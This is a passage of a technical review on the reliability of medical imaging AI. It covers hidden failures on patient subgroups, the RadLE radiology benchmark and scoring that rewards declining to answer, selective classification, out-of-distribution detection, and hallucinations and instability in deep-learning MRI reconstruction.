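Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubted whether their collections were a fair test. Some require a network trained on photographs to recognise cartoons, but anybody who needed that could label a few cartoons. They suggested images from different hospitals or cities as more realistic tests.

Later work offers two explanations for the disappointing results. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that many methods add a penalty to the ordinary loss, and that reducing the penalty leaves the ordinary loss higher than it needs to be. This can hurt accuracy on both familiar and new images. The paper proposes reducing the penalty only in ways that keep the ordinary loss as low as training can make it, and its experiments support the idea. The other explanation is that ordinary training already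 learns good features for new domains. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Rosenfeld and colleagues found this in 2022, and also found that retraining the last layer on the new domain gives strong results. That is encouraging for a hospital that can label some of its own X-rays, but it doesn't solve the original problem, in which no images from the new domain are available.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

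A network can also fail on a group of patients within the hospital that supplied its training images. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest. The network had trained on the same NIH X-rays that Zech's team used. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases showed no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the air out.

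The radiologist then recorded whether each pneumothorax in the test set had a drain, and 80% did. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The network was therefore worse at detecting the cases that most need to be found, because a patient with a drain is already being treated and is usually out of danger, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

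These figures alone do not prove that the network was relying on drains, because untreated cases might be harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence from other networks trained to detect pneumothorax. Their confidence that a patient had the condition was consistently higher when a drain was present. This held for men and women, and for patients with and without a pneumothorax. Patients without one had no collapsed lung to see, so differences in its visibility could not explain the higher confidence in their cases.

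### Finding groups that nobody labelled

Group DRO can give more weight to pneumothoraxes without drains only if someone has recorded which X-rays show a drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding groups that nobody had labelled. One of them, searching through the model's errors, found the group without drains, but this method relies on a person noticing a pattern and can miss rare groups.

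An expert can also list the important subgroups beforehand and label them in the test set. Doing this for a hip-fracture network with an AUC of 0.994 showed that it detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. The 90.0% figure is rough because there were just 38 subtle fractures. This method also cannot find a subgroup that the expert did not think of.

The third way is to have a program sort the test images into clusters with similar features, then compare the clusters' error rates. Among the pneumothorax images, 17% of those in a high-error cluster had chest drains, compared with 84% in a low-error cluster. That difference would have given a radiologist strong reason to suspect that the errors were linked to missing drains. On a collection of bone X-rays, the clusters barely separated the known subgroups.

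*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a weakness in clustering by features. Training encourages a network to discard differences that do not help with its task, such as small variations in how a machine took the image. Those differences can still cause errors, but they may be too faint in the features for clustering to find. Hospital records do not contain them, so breaking results down by recorded attributes such as age or sex misses them too.

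Missing labels still hamper research on the drains. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses a large X-ray collection that does not record drains, so it relies on another network trained to detect them. That network had an AUC of 0.84 on a test of only 60 images, and the study kept only the X-rays with the most clear-cut scores.

The newer vision-language models also have uneven results. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested both general models and models adapted for medicine, and found that a model with good overall accuracy can still fail badly on particular diagnoses. The labels in the NIH collection come from written reports and are sometimes wrong, so the study repeated its main test on X-rays in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax. It also gave every demographic group the same mix of diagnoses,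 since otherwise a model can seem worse for one group of patients only because that group has more of the difficult conditions.

Pretraining can reduce the need for group labels when people already know what the shortcut is. In a harder version of Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in every training image, so there are no rare groups to balance or give more weight. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 83.0% on this version, compared with 85.6% on the usual one. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports more than 90% on both versions after pretraining a vision-language model to ignore backgrounds. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 38.4% on the harder version. The pretraining method needs no labelled examples of birds on the wrong background, but its developers had to know that the background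 was the problem.

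## Radiology's Last Exam: rewarding a system for declining to answer

Nobody can list every group of patients on which a network will fail. A system that declined to answer when it was likely to be wrong would limit the harm, even in groups nobody had thought of. But most tests give no credit for declining. Radiology's Last Exam, or RadLE, is a collection of difficult X-rays and scans from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. The original version counted only right answers, but the 2026 version also rewards a system for declining to answer.

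### Fifty cases and no way to decline

The laboratory tests general-purpose chatbots because doctors and patients already show them scans. For version 1, described in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) gathered cases from radiologists at several institutions. Two experienced radiologists then selected 50: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. The cases were deliberately hard, but each had a single diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. Four qualified radiologists, four trainees and five models gave one diagnosis per case. An exact match earned one point and a partly correct answer half a point.

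| Reader | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified radiologists | 83% | 75–90% |
| Trainees | 45% | 39–52% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 20–42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 19–39% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% | 14–33% |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 0–3% |

The instructions required models to give only a diagnosis, with no statement of uncertainty, so a model that was unsure had to guess. The two radiologists had also excluded cases with a broad range of possible diagnoses, where a careful doctor would be most reluctant to commit to one. Version 1 therefore measured accuracy on hard images with definite answers, but could not show whether a model gave any sign of which answers were wrong.

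Two months later the laboratory tested a newer Google model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, on the same cases. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 51% through the model's web page and an average of 57% over three runs through its programming interface. The model correctly diagnosed a case of appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for intussusception, in which one stretch of bowel slides into the next.

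The claim in that title is less certain than the improvement over GPT-5. On 50 cases, the difference between 51% and 45% is three points. The trainees' 45% is also doubtful, because the original paper reports that they scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which gives 56% overall. The same calculation reproduces every model's overall score, so the discrepancy seems to affect only the human figures. If 56% is right, Gemini 3 Pro roughly equalled the trainees. Either way, it scored far below the qualified radiologists.

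### Points for confidence

The laboratory released version 2.0 in July 2026, with 200 cases and 16 models. Readers now rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know", according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Suvrankar Datta, who leads the laboratory, described the scoring in an interview with the medical broadcaster ReachMD:

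points = confidence × (+1 if the answer is right, −1 if it is wrong)

"I don't know" scores zero. The scoring rule allows at most 800 points over 200 cases, but The Decoder reports a maximum of 2,000. The two accounts would agree if each level of confidence were worth 2.5 points, making a right answer with full confidence worth 10, but neither account includes this conversion.

The radiologists scored 988.7 points and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, with accuracy close to the radiologists', but it did not lead on points. To see how this can happen, suppose a hypothetical model answers all 200 cases with full confidence, gaining 10 points for each correct answer and losing 10 for each wrong one. If it gets 120 right, it scores 1,200 − 800 = 400. A second model gets 110 right, gets 30 wrong and declines the other 60. It scores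 1,100 − 300 = 800, twice as much as the first model, even though it made fewer correct diagnoses.

Models that behave very differently can also get the same total. A model that answers every case with full confidence and gets 138 right scores 760, but it would misdiagnose nearly a third of the patients. A model that gets 76 right and declines the other 124 also scores 760. It would misdiagnose no one but leave most of the cases to a radiologist.

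The laboratory therefore publishes separate rankings for accuracy and for readiness to hand cases over. The handover ranking combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it answers, and how well it refers uncertain ones to a specialist. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led it, so each of the three rankings had a different leader. Open-weight models and models trained for medicine did much worse. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The researchers say several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often.

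Experts do not always recognise their own mistakes either. גואטה (2026), in *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* ("80% confidence, only 37% success"), reports on research by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital in which professionals correctly diagnosed about 37% of difficult X-rays while remaining very confident. Someone with that accuracy who expressed full confidence on every case would score about −520 points on a 200-case test with the same maximum score as RadLE. The research involved different people and images, so it does not cast doubt on the RadLE radiologists' score of 988.7, but it does suggest that the score is a result for one panel and not a general measure of human judgement.

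### When does answering pay?

The incentive in a scoring rule takes only a line of algebra. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer cost c points, and declining earn nothing. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − c(1 − p)

This is above zero when p is greater than c/(1 + c). If wrong answers cost nothing, as in RadLE's version 1, any guess with some chance of success is worth making. If a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, answering pays above 50%. To set the bar at some other probability t, the penalty has to be

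c = t/(1 − t)

For a bar of 90%, the penalty c for a wrong answer is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. A reader with a 95% chance of being right can then expect to gain 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 points by answering, while a reader with an 85% chance can expect to lose 0.5 points.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring by accuracy alone helps explain why language models state false things confidently. Most prominent benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Of two models with the same knowledge, the one that guesses will rank higher, so companies that develop models to do well on these benchmarks will end up with models that guess. They propose stating in each question a confidence threshold t, above which the model should answer, and the matching penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t), so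 that the model can adjust how readily it answers.

RadLE 2.0 fits this argument, since many models guessed even though they could decline. But it tested only finished models, so it cannot show that earlier benchmarks caused the guessing. Kalai and colleagues themselves trace some errors to an earlier stage, when a model learns from text in which some facts appear too rarely to show any pattern.

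RadLE's rule does not reward a reader for using the confidence scale honestly. A reader who answers with confidence k and has probability p of being right has an expected score of k(2p − 1). Whenever p is above 0.5, this is highest at the maximum confidence of 4. For example, a reader with a 60% chance of being right expects 0.4 points at a confidence of 2 and 0.8 at a confidence of 4. Two equally capable readers could therefore get quite different totals because one used the middle of the scale and the other used the top.

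For honest ratings to pay, the penalty has to rise faster than the reward. This scale would do it:

| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong | Best choice when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | below 50% |
| Low | +1 | −1 | 50% to 75% |
| Medium | +2 | −4 | 75% to 90% |
| High | +3 | −13 | above 90% |

Each step up adds one point if the answer is right. If it is wrong, successive steps subtract a further 1, 3 and 9 points, which are the penalties for confidence thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%.

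How confident a system should be before it answers depends on what happens to the cases it declines. Passing a case on takes up a radiologist's time, and if the system loses d points for that, answering gives the higher expected score when p is greater than (c − d)/(1 + c). With c at 9 and d at 0.5, the threshold drops from 90% to 85%. Declining is much worse where no doctor is available, and raising d to 4 lowers the threshold to 50%. Datta told ReachMD that India has about 19 radiologists per million people, and that in a village without a trained doctor he would rather people had a chatbot with medical knowledge than relied on whoever sells them medicines.

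### Selective classification

A classifier that may decline is called a selective classifier. The usual kind adds a score s and a threshold τ to an ordinary network f:

answer f(x) if s(x) ≥ τ; otherwise decline

The score is often the network's confidence. Coverage is the share of images that the classifier answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should raise selective accuracy.

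Suppose a network classifies ten images and gets seven right. Ordered from most to least confident, its answers are right, right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong. For a perfect score, all seven right answers would have to come before the three wrong ones.

| Coverage | Selective accuracy | With perfect ordering | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 50% | 80% | 100% | 20 points |
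| 70% | 86% | 100% | 14 points |
| 80% | 75% | 87.5% | 12.5 points |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among the answers against coverage. The ideal curve depends only on a, the network's accuracy when it answers everything. On this curve, selective accuracy is 100% up to a coverage of a, then a divided by the coverage, because every further answer is wrong.

Requiring 90% selective accuracy is weaker than requiring each answer to have a 90% chance of being correct. A system that is right on 99% of the easier half of the cases it answers and 81% of the harder half has a selective accuracy of 90%, but nobody who wants a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis should accept its answers on the harder half. A hospital choosing a threshold needs to check the accuracy of the answers just above it as well as the average.

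### What keeps a system from the ideal curve

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) calls the distance from the ideal curve the selective classification gap and traces it to five sources. The first is noise in the task itself. If two patients have indistinguishable X-rays and only one has pneumonia, the same answer will be wrong for one of them, and a score based on the image can't be used to determine which. The second is that the network may be too limited to learn the pattern that separates easy cases from hard ones. The third is that, even when it has learned the pattern, its score may rank some wrong answers above right ones. The fourth is statistical error from having a finite number of labelled images. The fifth covers implementation faults and changes in the images after the hospital has set the threshold.

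Better calibration does little to fix most of this. Suppose a correction replaces every score s with h(s), where h is strictly increasing. The images with s above τ are exactly those with h(s) above h(τ), so the classifier can answer the same sets of images as before, and the risk–coverage curve does not change. If a network has a confidence of 0.99 on its wrong answers and 0.95 on its right ones, lowering these to 0.70 and 0.60 may improve calibration, but raising the threshold still removes the right answers before the wrong ones.

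Temperature scaling divides a network's scores by a constant, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. With more than two labels, this can change which images the network is most confident about. For example, a picture with scores of 4, 3 and −10 has a confidence of 0.73, and one with scores of 1.8, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.75. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.62 and 0.55, so the order reverses. The effect is usually small, and Rabanser and Papernot found that such corrections rarely change the ranking enough to close much of the gap. Corrections that also used the network's internal features worked better because they could move individual images up or down the ranking.

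### Training a network to decline

Another approach is to make declining part of the training. SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced in 2019, adds an output g(x) between 0 and 1 for how readily the network should answer. In simplified form its loss is

Σₙ g(xₙ) ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) / Σₙ g(xₙ) + λ · max(0, c − coverage)²

Here coverage is the average of g over the training images, c is the target coverage, and λ sets how heavily the loss penalises falling short of it. The first part is the average loss on the images the network answers. Without the second part, the network could achieve a low loss by answering only a few easy images.

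When training a network to decline helps, the extra output it adds may not be the reason. In *Towards Better Selective Classification*, Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) took networks trained with SelectiveNet and similar methods, ignored the outputs meant for declining, and got better results by setting a threshold on the ordinary label scores. The special training had apparently produced better classifiers, and their ordinary scores were a better guide to their mistakes than the outputs meant for declining.

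Ordinary networks also differ widely in how well a threshold works on them. When Galil and colleagues compared 523 existing ImageNet classifiers, one vision transformer reached a selective accuracy of 99% at 47% coverage and 95% at 80% coverage. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, could not reach even 95%, however few images it answered, because some of its mistakes were among its most confident answers. Some of those mistakes may have been errors in ImageNet's labels, though the vision transformer was tested against the same labels.

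Distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce another's probabilities, gave consistently better results than ordinary training, pretraining on more images or adversarial training. The comparison covers existing networks from public collections, so it does not directly test these against networks trained to decline. But together with the result from Feng and colleagues, it suggests starting with a good ordinary network and a threshold, and adding special training only if it improves results on the hospital's own images.

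### Pictures that do not belong

A confidence threshold is meant for images whose correct label is one the network can output. Out-of-distribution detection is meant for other images, such as an X-ray of a disease absent from the training data. Confidence can miss these images because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the network's scores. Familiar images tend to produce larger scores than unfamiliar ones, but softmax discards the scores' overall size, so 13, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 3, 1 and 0.

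Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use a score that keeps this information:

familiarity = ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

It is close to the highest score when one label is well ahead. The following invented scores show how it differs from confidence in a network with the labels cat, dog and ship:

| Picture | Scores | Confidence | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear photograph of a cat | 13, 11, 10 | 0.84 | 13.2 |
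| An animal that could be a cat or a dog | 13, 13, 0 | 0.50 | 13.7 |
| A teapot | 3, 1, 0 | 0.84 | 3.2 |

Any confidence threshold that accepts the clear cat also accepts the teapot, and a familiarity threshold alone accepts the ambiguous animal, which has the highest familiarity score. With thresholds of 0.7 for confidence and 8 for familiarity, the program answers only on the clear cat. This is why it helps to give a system two scores, one for whether it can tell the labels apart and one for whether the picture belongs.

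Each threshold also rejects some pictures the network would have classified correctly. If each rejects 5% of them, the two together may reject up to 10%. Real scores overlap far more than those in the table. A network may give large scores to a foreign picture if the picture shares a texture or a background with the training images, and thresholds tuned on teapots may not work on an unfamiliar disease.

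X-rays from a new hospital are a middle case. Datta told ReachMD that models trained in northern India often miss very obvious cases of pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, in X-rays from southern India. The right label is on the list, so ideally the network would choose it. If it cannot, a low familiarity score would at least send the X-ray to a radiologist. But if every X-ray from the new hospital gets a low score, the system declines them all and the hospital gains nothing from buying it.

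### The same scan, asked three times

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different diagnoses for the same scan. In version 1, Datta and colleagues ran each model three times and measured how well its scores agreed, using a form of the κ used to compare the errors of people and machines. Claude Opus 4.1 had poor agreement between runs, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had moderate agreement, and o3 and GPT-5 had good agreement.

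Claude Opus 4.1's poor κ does not mean that its scores varied much between runs. Its accuracy was 1%, so it must have scored zero on nearly every case in every run. Suppose two runs each got one case right out of 50, but not the same one. Their scores would agree on 48 cases, or 96%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.98² + 0.02², also about 96%, so κ would be about −0.02.

The comparison also used scores rather than diagnoses. Two different wrong diagnoses both score zero, so they count as agreement, just like the same wrong diagnosis given twice. A patient who asks twice has reason to be suspicious of conflicting answers, but a repeated mistake looks like confirmation.

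Total scores are even weaker evidence of consistency. Gemini 3 Pro scored 29.5, 26 and 30 out of 50 in its three runs, and Datta and colleagues conclude that its performance is stable. But these similar totals may come from different cases. If every case were equally hard for the model and the runs were independent, it would be right all three times on only 0.59 × 0.52 × 0.60, or 18%, of the cases, which is about nine. If its successes overlapped as much as possible, the number would be about 26. (Both figures treat the half points as parts of right answers.) Publishing the number of cases the model solved in all three runs would show how consistent it was.

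A program can use disagreement between runs to decide when to decline. For example, it could ask the model about a scan five times and pass the scan to a radiologist unless at least four answers match. This works if right answers repeat and wrong ones vary. It fails when the model misreads the scan the same way each time, because the answers match and the program doesn't decline. A deep ensemble fails similarly when all its networks share a mistake.

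### What doctors do with the warning

Declining helps only if whoever receives the case examines it properly, and if the remaining answers deserve the trust people place in them. Datta told ReachMD that doctors get used to software that is usually right and stop checking it, which is called automation bias. In India, where trainees may have to report 100 to 200 scans a day, he expects them to correct fewer and fewer of the software's drafts. In Japan, the software checks a scan after the radiologist has written a report, and he expects radiologists there to become more casual because they count on it to catch what they miss. A system that declines the hard cases could make this worse by giving doctors a reason to believe everything it does answer.

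Some developers are trying to counter automation bias by showing doctors how far to trust each reading. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram* (Hall, 2026) reports on such a system for mammograms, with a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%. The second figure, the share of cleared cases that were free of cancer, is less impressive than it sounds, because fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer in ordinary screening, and a program that cleared everybody would reach 99%. The test probably included a far higher proportion of cancers than a screening clinic sees, so the 94.6% does not apply to ordinary screening. Neither figure shows whether doctors who saw the reliability signal caught more of the program's mistakes, which would take a comparison of doctors reading with and without the signal.

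## MRI reconstruction: when the network's output is itself an image

A radiologist who doubts a program's diagnosis can look at the scan and decide independently. That check is weaker when a network also produced the scan.

An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, which describe how quickly brightness varies across a picture and in which direction. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high ones carry edges and fine detail. The Fourier transform turns a full set of these measurements, known as k-space, into an image. The scanner collects k-space in lines, and its hardware limits how fast it can do so (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020, *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*). The main way to shorten a scan is therefore to collect fewer lines. At fourfold acceleration, the scanner collects a quarter of them, and a program has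 to compensate for the missing lines.

### Filling in the missing frequencies

To train a network for this, developers take full scans, delete most of the lines, and minimise the difference between the network's output and the image from the full scan:

L(w) = (1/N) Σₙ ‖f(yₙ; w) − xₙ‖²

Here yₙ is the reduced set of measurements, xₙ is the image from the full scan, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared differences over all pixels.

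Many networks also include a data-consistency step, which pushes the image towards agreement with the measurements. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

x ← x − λA*(Ax − y)

A calculates the measurements the scanner would have made of image x, and A* turns the difference between these and the actual measurements into a correction to the image. The network alternates several times between cleaning up the image and applying this correction.

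A two-pixel image shows what the step can and cannot correct. It has two frequencies, the sum of the pixels and their difference. Suppose the scanner measures only the sum, which is 10, and the network outputs pixel values of 6 and 2. Their sum is 2 too low, so with λ at 0.5, the step adds 1 to each pixel, giving 7 and 3, which fits the measurement exactly. But the step leaves the difference at the network's value of 4, even though pixel values of 5 and 5, or 10 and 0, would fit the measurement just as well.

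Real scans have the same problem. Bhadra and colleagues point out in *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* that reduced measurements generally do not determine a single image, even without noise. A false blood vessel made up entirely of unmeasured frequencies would pass any check against the measurements.

The values the network gives the two pixels depend on its training images. Suppose that, of the training images that fit the measurement, 99% show healthy tissue, with pixel values of 5 and 5, and 1% show a lesion, with values of 8 and 2. The network then minimizes its average squared error by always returning 5.03 and 4.97, so the lesion practically disappears from the images of patients who have one.

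### How little a missing lesion changes the score

Researchers usually score a reconstruction by comparing it with the image from the full scan. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, is

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(max² / MSE)

where max is the highest possible pixel value and MSE is the average squared error per pixel. Higher is better.

An image of 320 by 320 pixels, with values from 0 to 1 and a typical error of 0.03 per pixel, has a PSNR of 30.5. If the network erases a lesion of 5 by 5 pixels that was 0.3 brighter than its surroundings, the PSNR falls by only 0.1. Another network that erased the lesion but had a typical error of 0.029 elsewhere would score 30.6, higher than the network that kept it. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, calculate that erasing a small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres from a whole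 brain scan would change the PSNR by even less, about 0.03.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the two images in small overlapping windows. For each window it calculates

SSIM = (2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐ_b + c₂) / ((μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂))

Here μₐ and μ_b are the average brightness of the window in each image, σₐ² and σ_b² are the variances, σₐ_b is the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. SSIM responds to lost patterns as well as to wrong brightness, but the final score is again an average, taken over all windows. With windows of 7 by 7 pixels, 121 of nearly 100,000 windows overlap the lesion. If SSIM fell from 1 to 0 in all 121, the average would drop by about 0.001.

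### What radiologists saw in the fastMRI challenge

Muckley's team, from Facebook and New York University, compared SSIM with radiologists' judgement in a public competition using 7,299 brain scans. Eight groups entered, and the organisers used SSIM to choose three finalists in each of three tracks: fourfold acceleration, eightfold acceleration, and fourfold acceleration on scanners from manufacturers not in the training data. Six radiologists then ranked the finalists on six cases per track by how well the images showed the abnormalities, using the full scan as a reference.

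In 16 of the 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM also got the best ranking from the radiologists. SSIM was less useful for separating the runners-up at fourfold acceleration, which averaged 0.960 and 0.959 but were ranked in the opposite order by the radiologists. The radiologists also often disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.457 at fourfold acceleration and 0.386 at eightfold, on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

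The radiologists also found hallucinations, realistic-looking features that were not in the patient. One network added a false vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. Another added a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft, and a third added a false groove or vessel on the brain's surface. Some networks made an abnormality look like normal anatomy. These images still had high SSIM scores, whereas one team lost about 0.3 of SSIM by making the air around the head almost black, even though that air has no medical importance.

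Several radiologists said that none of the images at eightfold acceleration or from the unfamiliar scanners would be acceptable. Part of the trouble with the unfamiliar scanners was that one maker's machines discarded some extra frequency data before saving the file, which could lower SSIM by 0.1 to 0.4 if developers did not adjust for it.

Muckley and colleagues give examples of hallucinations but not how often they occurred, and 18 cases would be too few to estimate a rate. The organisers simulated fast scans by deleting lines from full ones, and they recommend repeating the tests on real fast scans.

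### Three tests for instability

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, had looked for such failures deliberately, in six networks for MRI or CT. One test used gradients to search for a tiny change r to the image that alters the reconstruction as much as possible, by maximising

½‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

The second part keeps r small. Another test added card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to the images, as stand-ins for small tumours, and checked whether they still appeared in the reconstructions. The remaining test gave each network more measurements than it had trained with, which should improve the image.

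| Network | Tiny changes | Added symbols or letters | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep MRI | Severe errors | Kept | Better |
| AUTOMAP (MRI) | Severe errors | Kept | Cannot accept them |
| MRI-VN | Severe errors | Partly degraded | No better |
| DAGAN (MRI) | – | Blurred | Worse |
| Med 50 (CT) | Moderately unstable | – | Worse |
| Ell 50 (CT) | – | Lost | Worse |

Large distortions are easy to recognise as faults. Antun and colleagues were more worried about a change to one Deep MRI input that was too small to see but produced a wrong image that looked anatomically possible. Deep MRI did keep every added symbol, although it had never trained on any, so a network can pass one test and fail another. Ell 50's failure is less surprising because its training images contained only ellipses.

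For comparison, Antun's team tested compressed sensing, the leading approach before neural networks. It searches for an image that fits the measurements and is simple by some fixed rule, such as having few changes in brightness. The alterations that caused errors in the networks' reconstructions hardly affected those from compressed sensing. The team concluded that deep learning typically gives unstable reconstruction methods, but left open whether such errors are rare in practice.

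### Are the older methods any safer?

That comparison was incomplete because Antun's team had searched for changes that would disrupt the networks and then tried the same changes on compressed sensing. Genzel and colleagues also searched separately for changes that would disrupt a classical method. They tested more than 25 networks, and in every setting found some that were at least as robust as the classical method. On knee scans, large worst-case changes made tiny vessels appear in the fat around the joint but left the medically important centre mostly intact. The same amount of random noise did not harm the networks' images.

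One likely cause of instability is training on measurements that match the target image perfectly. This happens when developers create the measurements by deleting lines from a full scan, and the network then never learns to cope with a mismatch. The remedy is to add fresh random noise to the measurements during training. In a test on handwritten digits, a network trained without this noise broke down when the worst-case change reached about 15% of the size of the measurements, while a network trained with it did not.

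Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, reached a similar conclusion with different networks. Their classical method minimises

‖Ax − y‖² + λ‖Hx‖₁

H describes the image as a combination of patterns of different sizes, and the second term, the sum of their strengths, favours images that need few of them. Changes designed against this classical method badly damaged its images but only mildly affected a network's. The classical method and the networks lost similar amounts of SSIM on knee scans from another source, partly because someone has to choose the classical method's λ using familiar images. On 22 knee images with marked abnormalities, the newest network had the smallest error within the marked areas and the classical method had the largest.

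The two sides agree that worst-case changes exist and that nobody is likely to attack a scanner. They disagree about whether instability is a particular weakness of neural networks. The later experiments are more convincing on this point because they included attacks on every method. The evidence on training with noise is less clear. Genzel and colleagues suggest that the networks in the earlier study were trained without it, but AUTOMAP was trained on noisy measurements and still failed. The replies also measured error mainly with averages over pixels, which Genzel and colleagues acknowledge can miss small features. The 22 knee images address this problem directly, but they are a small sample.

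No reconstruction method can escape the problem entirely. Suppose the scanner in the two-pixel example also measures 1% of the difference between the pixels. That measurement is 0 for the healthy image (5 and 5) and 0.06 for the lesion (8 and 2). A program that gets both images right has to change each pixel by 3 when the measurement changes by 0.06, so noise of that size could create or erase a lesion. A program that ignores such small changes is stable but gets one of the images wrong. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this tradeoff for both classical methods and networks.

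*Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reports that changes too small to see made two standard networks invent detail in fastMRI images, and concludes that ordinary noise could easily do the same. The experiment doesn't show this, because random noise is very unlikely to match a worst-case change.

### Diffusion models and uncertainty maps

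Diffusion models can also reconstruct a scan, if the program adjusts the image to better match the measurements as it removes the noise. They avoid the blur caused by averaging, but they can produce a sharp image that is wrong. In the two-pixel example, a perfectly trained diffusion model given only the sum would return 5 and 5 in 99% of runs and 8 and 2 in 1%, whether or not the patient had a lesion.

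Because the runs differ, a program can repeat the reconstruction and map how much each pixel varies. A radiologist could use this uncertainty map to spot details that came from the model. But in this example, there is about a 90% chance that all ten runs would return 5 and 5, and the map would then show no uncertainty. Conformal prediction could widen the ranges until they contain the true pixel value at a chosen rate, but that rate holds only on average. Since most pixels are not part of a lesion, the ranges could meet it and still miss the true values inside one.

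Other researchers are developing measures of invented structure, including a "hallucination index" from 2024 and the method in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026). Invented details are hard to find without a full scan for comparison. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) considered searching the fastMRI collection for different images that fit the same reduced measurements, but concluded that this search could not be used to predict or detect hallucinations.

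### Judging a reconstruction by the diagnosis

A more direct test is whether doctors reach the right diagnosis from the faster scan. The review *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* reports that too much smoothing can make healthy prostate tissue resemble a known sign of cancer, and can also hide subtle findings near the edge of the gland.

Few studies take even the preliminary step of comparing scores with doctors' opinions. Of the 263 brain MRI studies that Mai and colleagues reviewed, only 18 recorded both an image-quality score and radiologists' assessments of the same data. The true number may be higher, because the reviewers took most of this information from titles and abstracts. None of the 263 used a model observer, a program that stands in for a radiologist on a defined task such as detecting a lesion of a certain size. *Evaluating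 the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) uses one to judge how much fine detail survives reconstruction.

Doctors' ratings of image quality are not enough either. *Accelerating Stroke MRI with Diffusion Probabilistic Models through Large-Scale Pre-training* (2026) had two readers compare standard scans with accelerated ones. The first reader saw scans from 80 people and rated the accelerated images significantly better overall. The second saw scans from 21 people and found no significant difference in overall quality, but rated the standard images significantly better on noise. Their agreement ranged from fair to worse than chance, depending on which aspect of the image they were rating. The ratings also do not measure whether either reader would have missed a stroke.

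A test of diagnosis would also need many more patients. If a reconstruction method erases one small stroke in 50, a test on 80 patients with one such stroke each would have a 20% chance of including no erased strokes. With 21 patients, the chance would be 65%.

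## Breast screening in Sweden: counting the cancers that were missed

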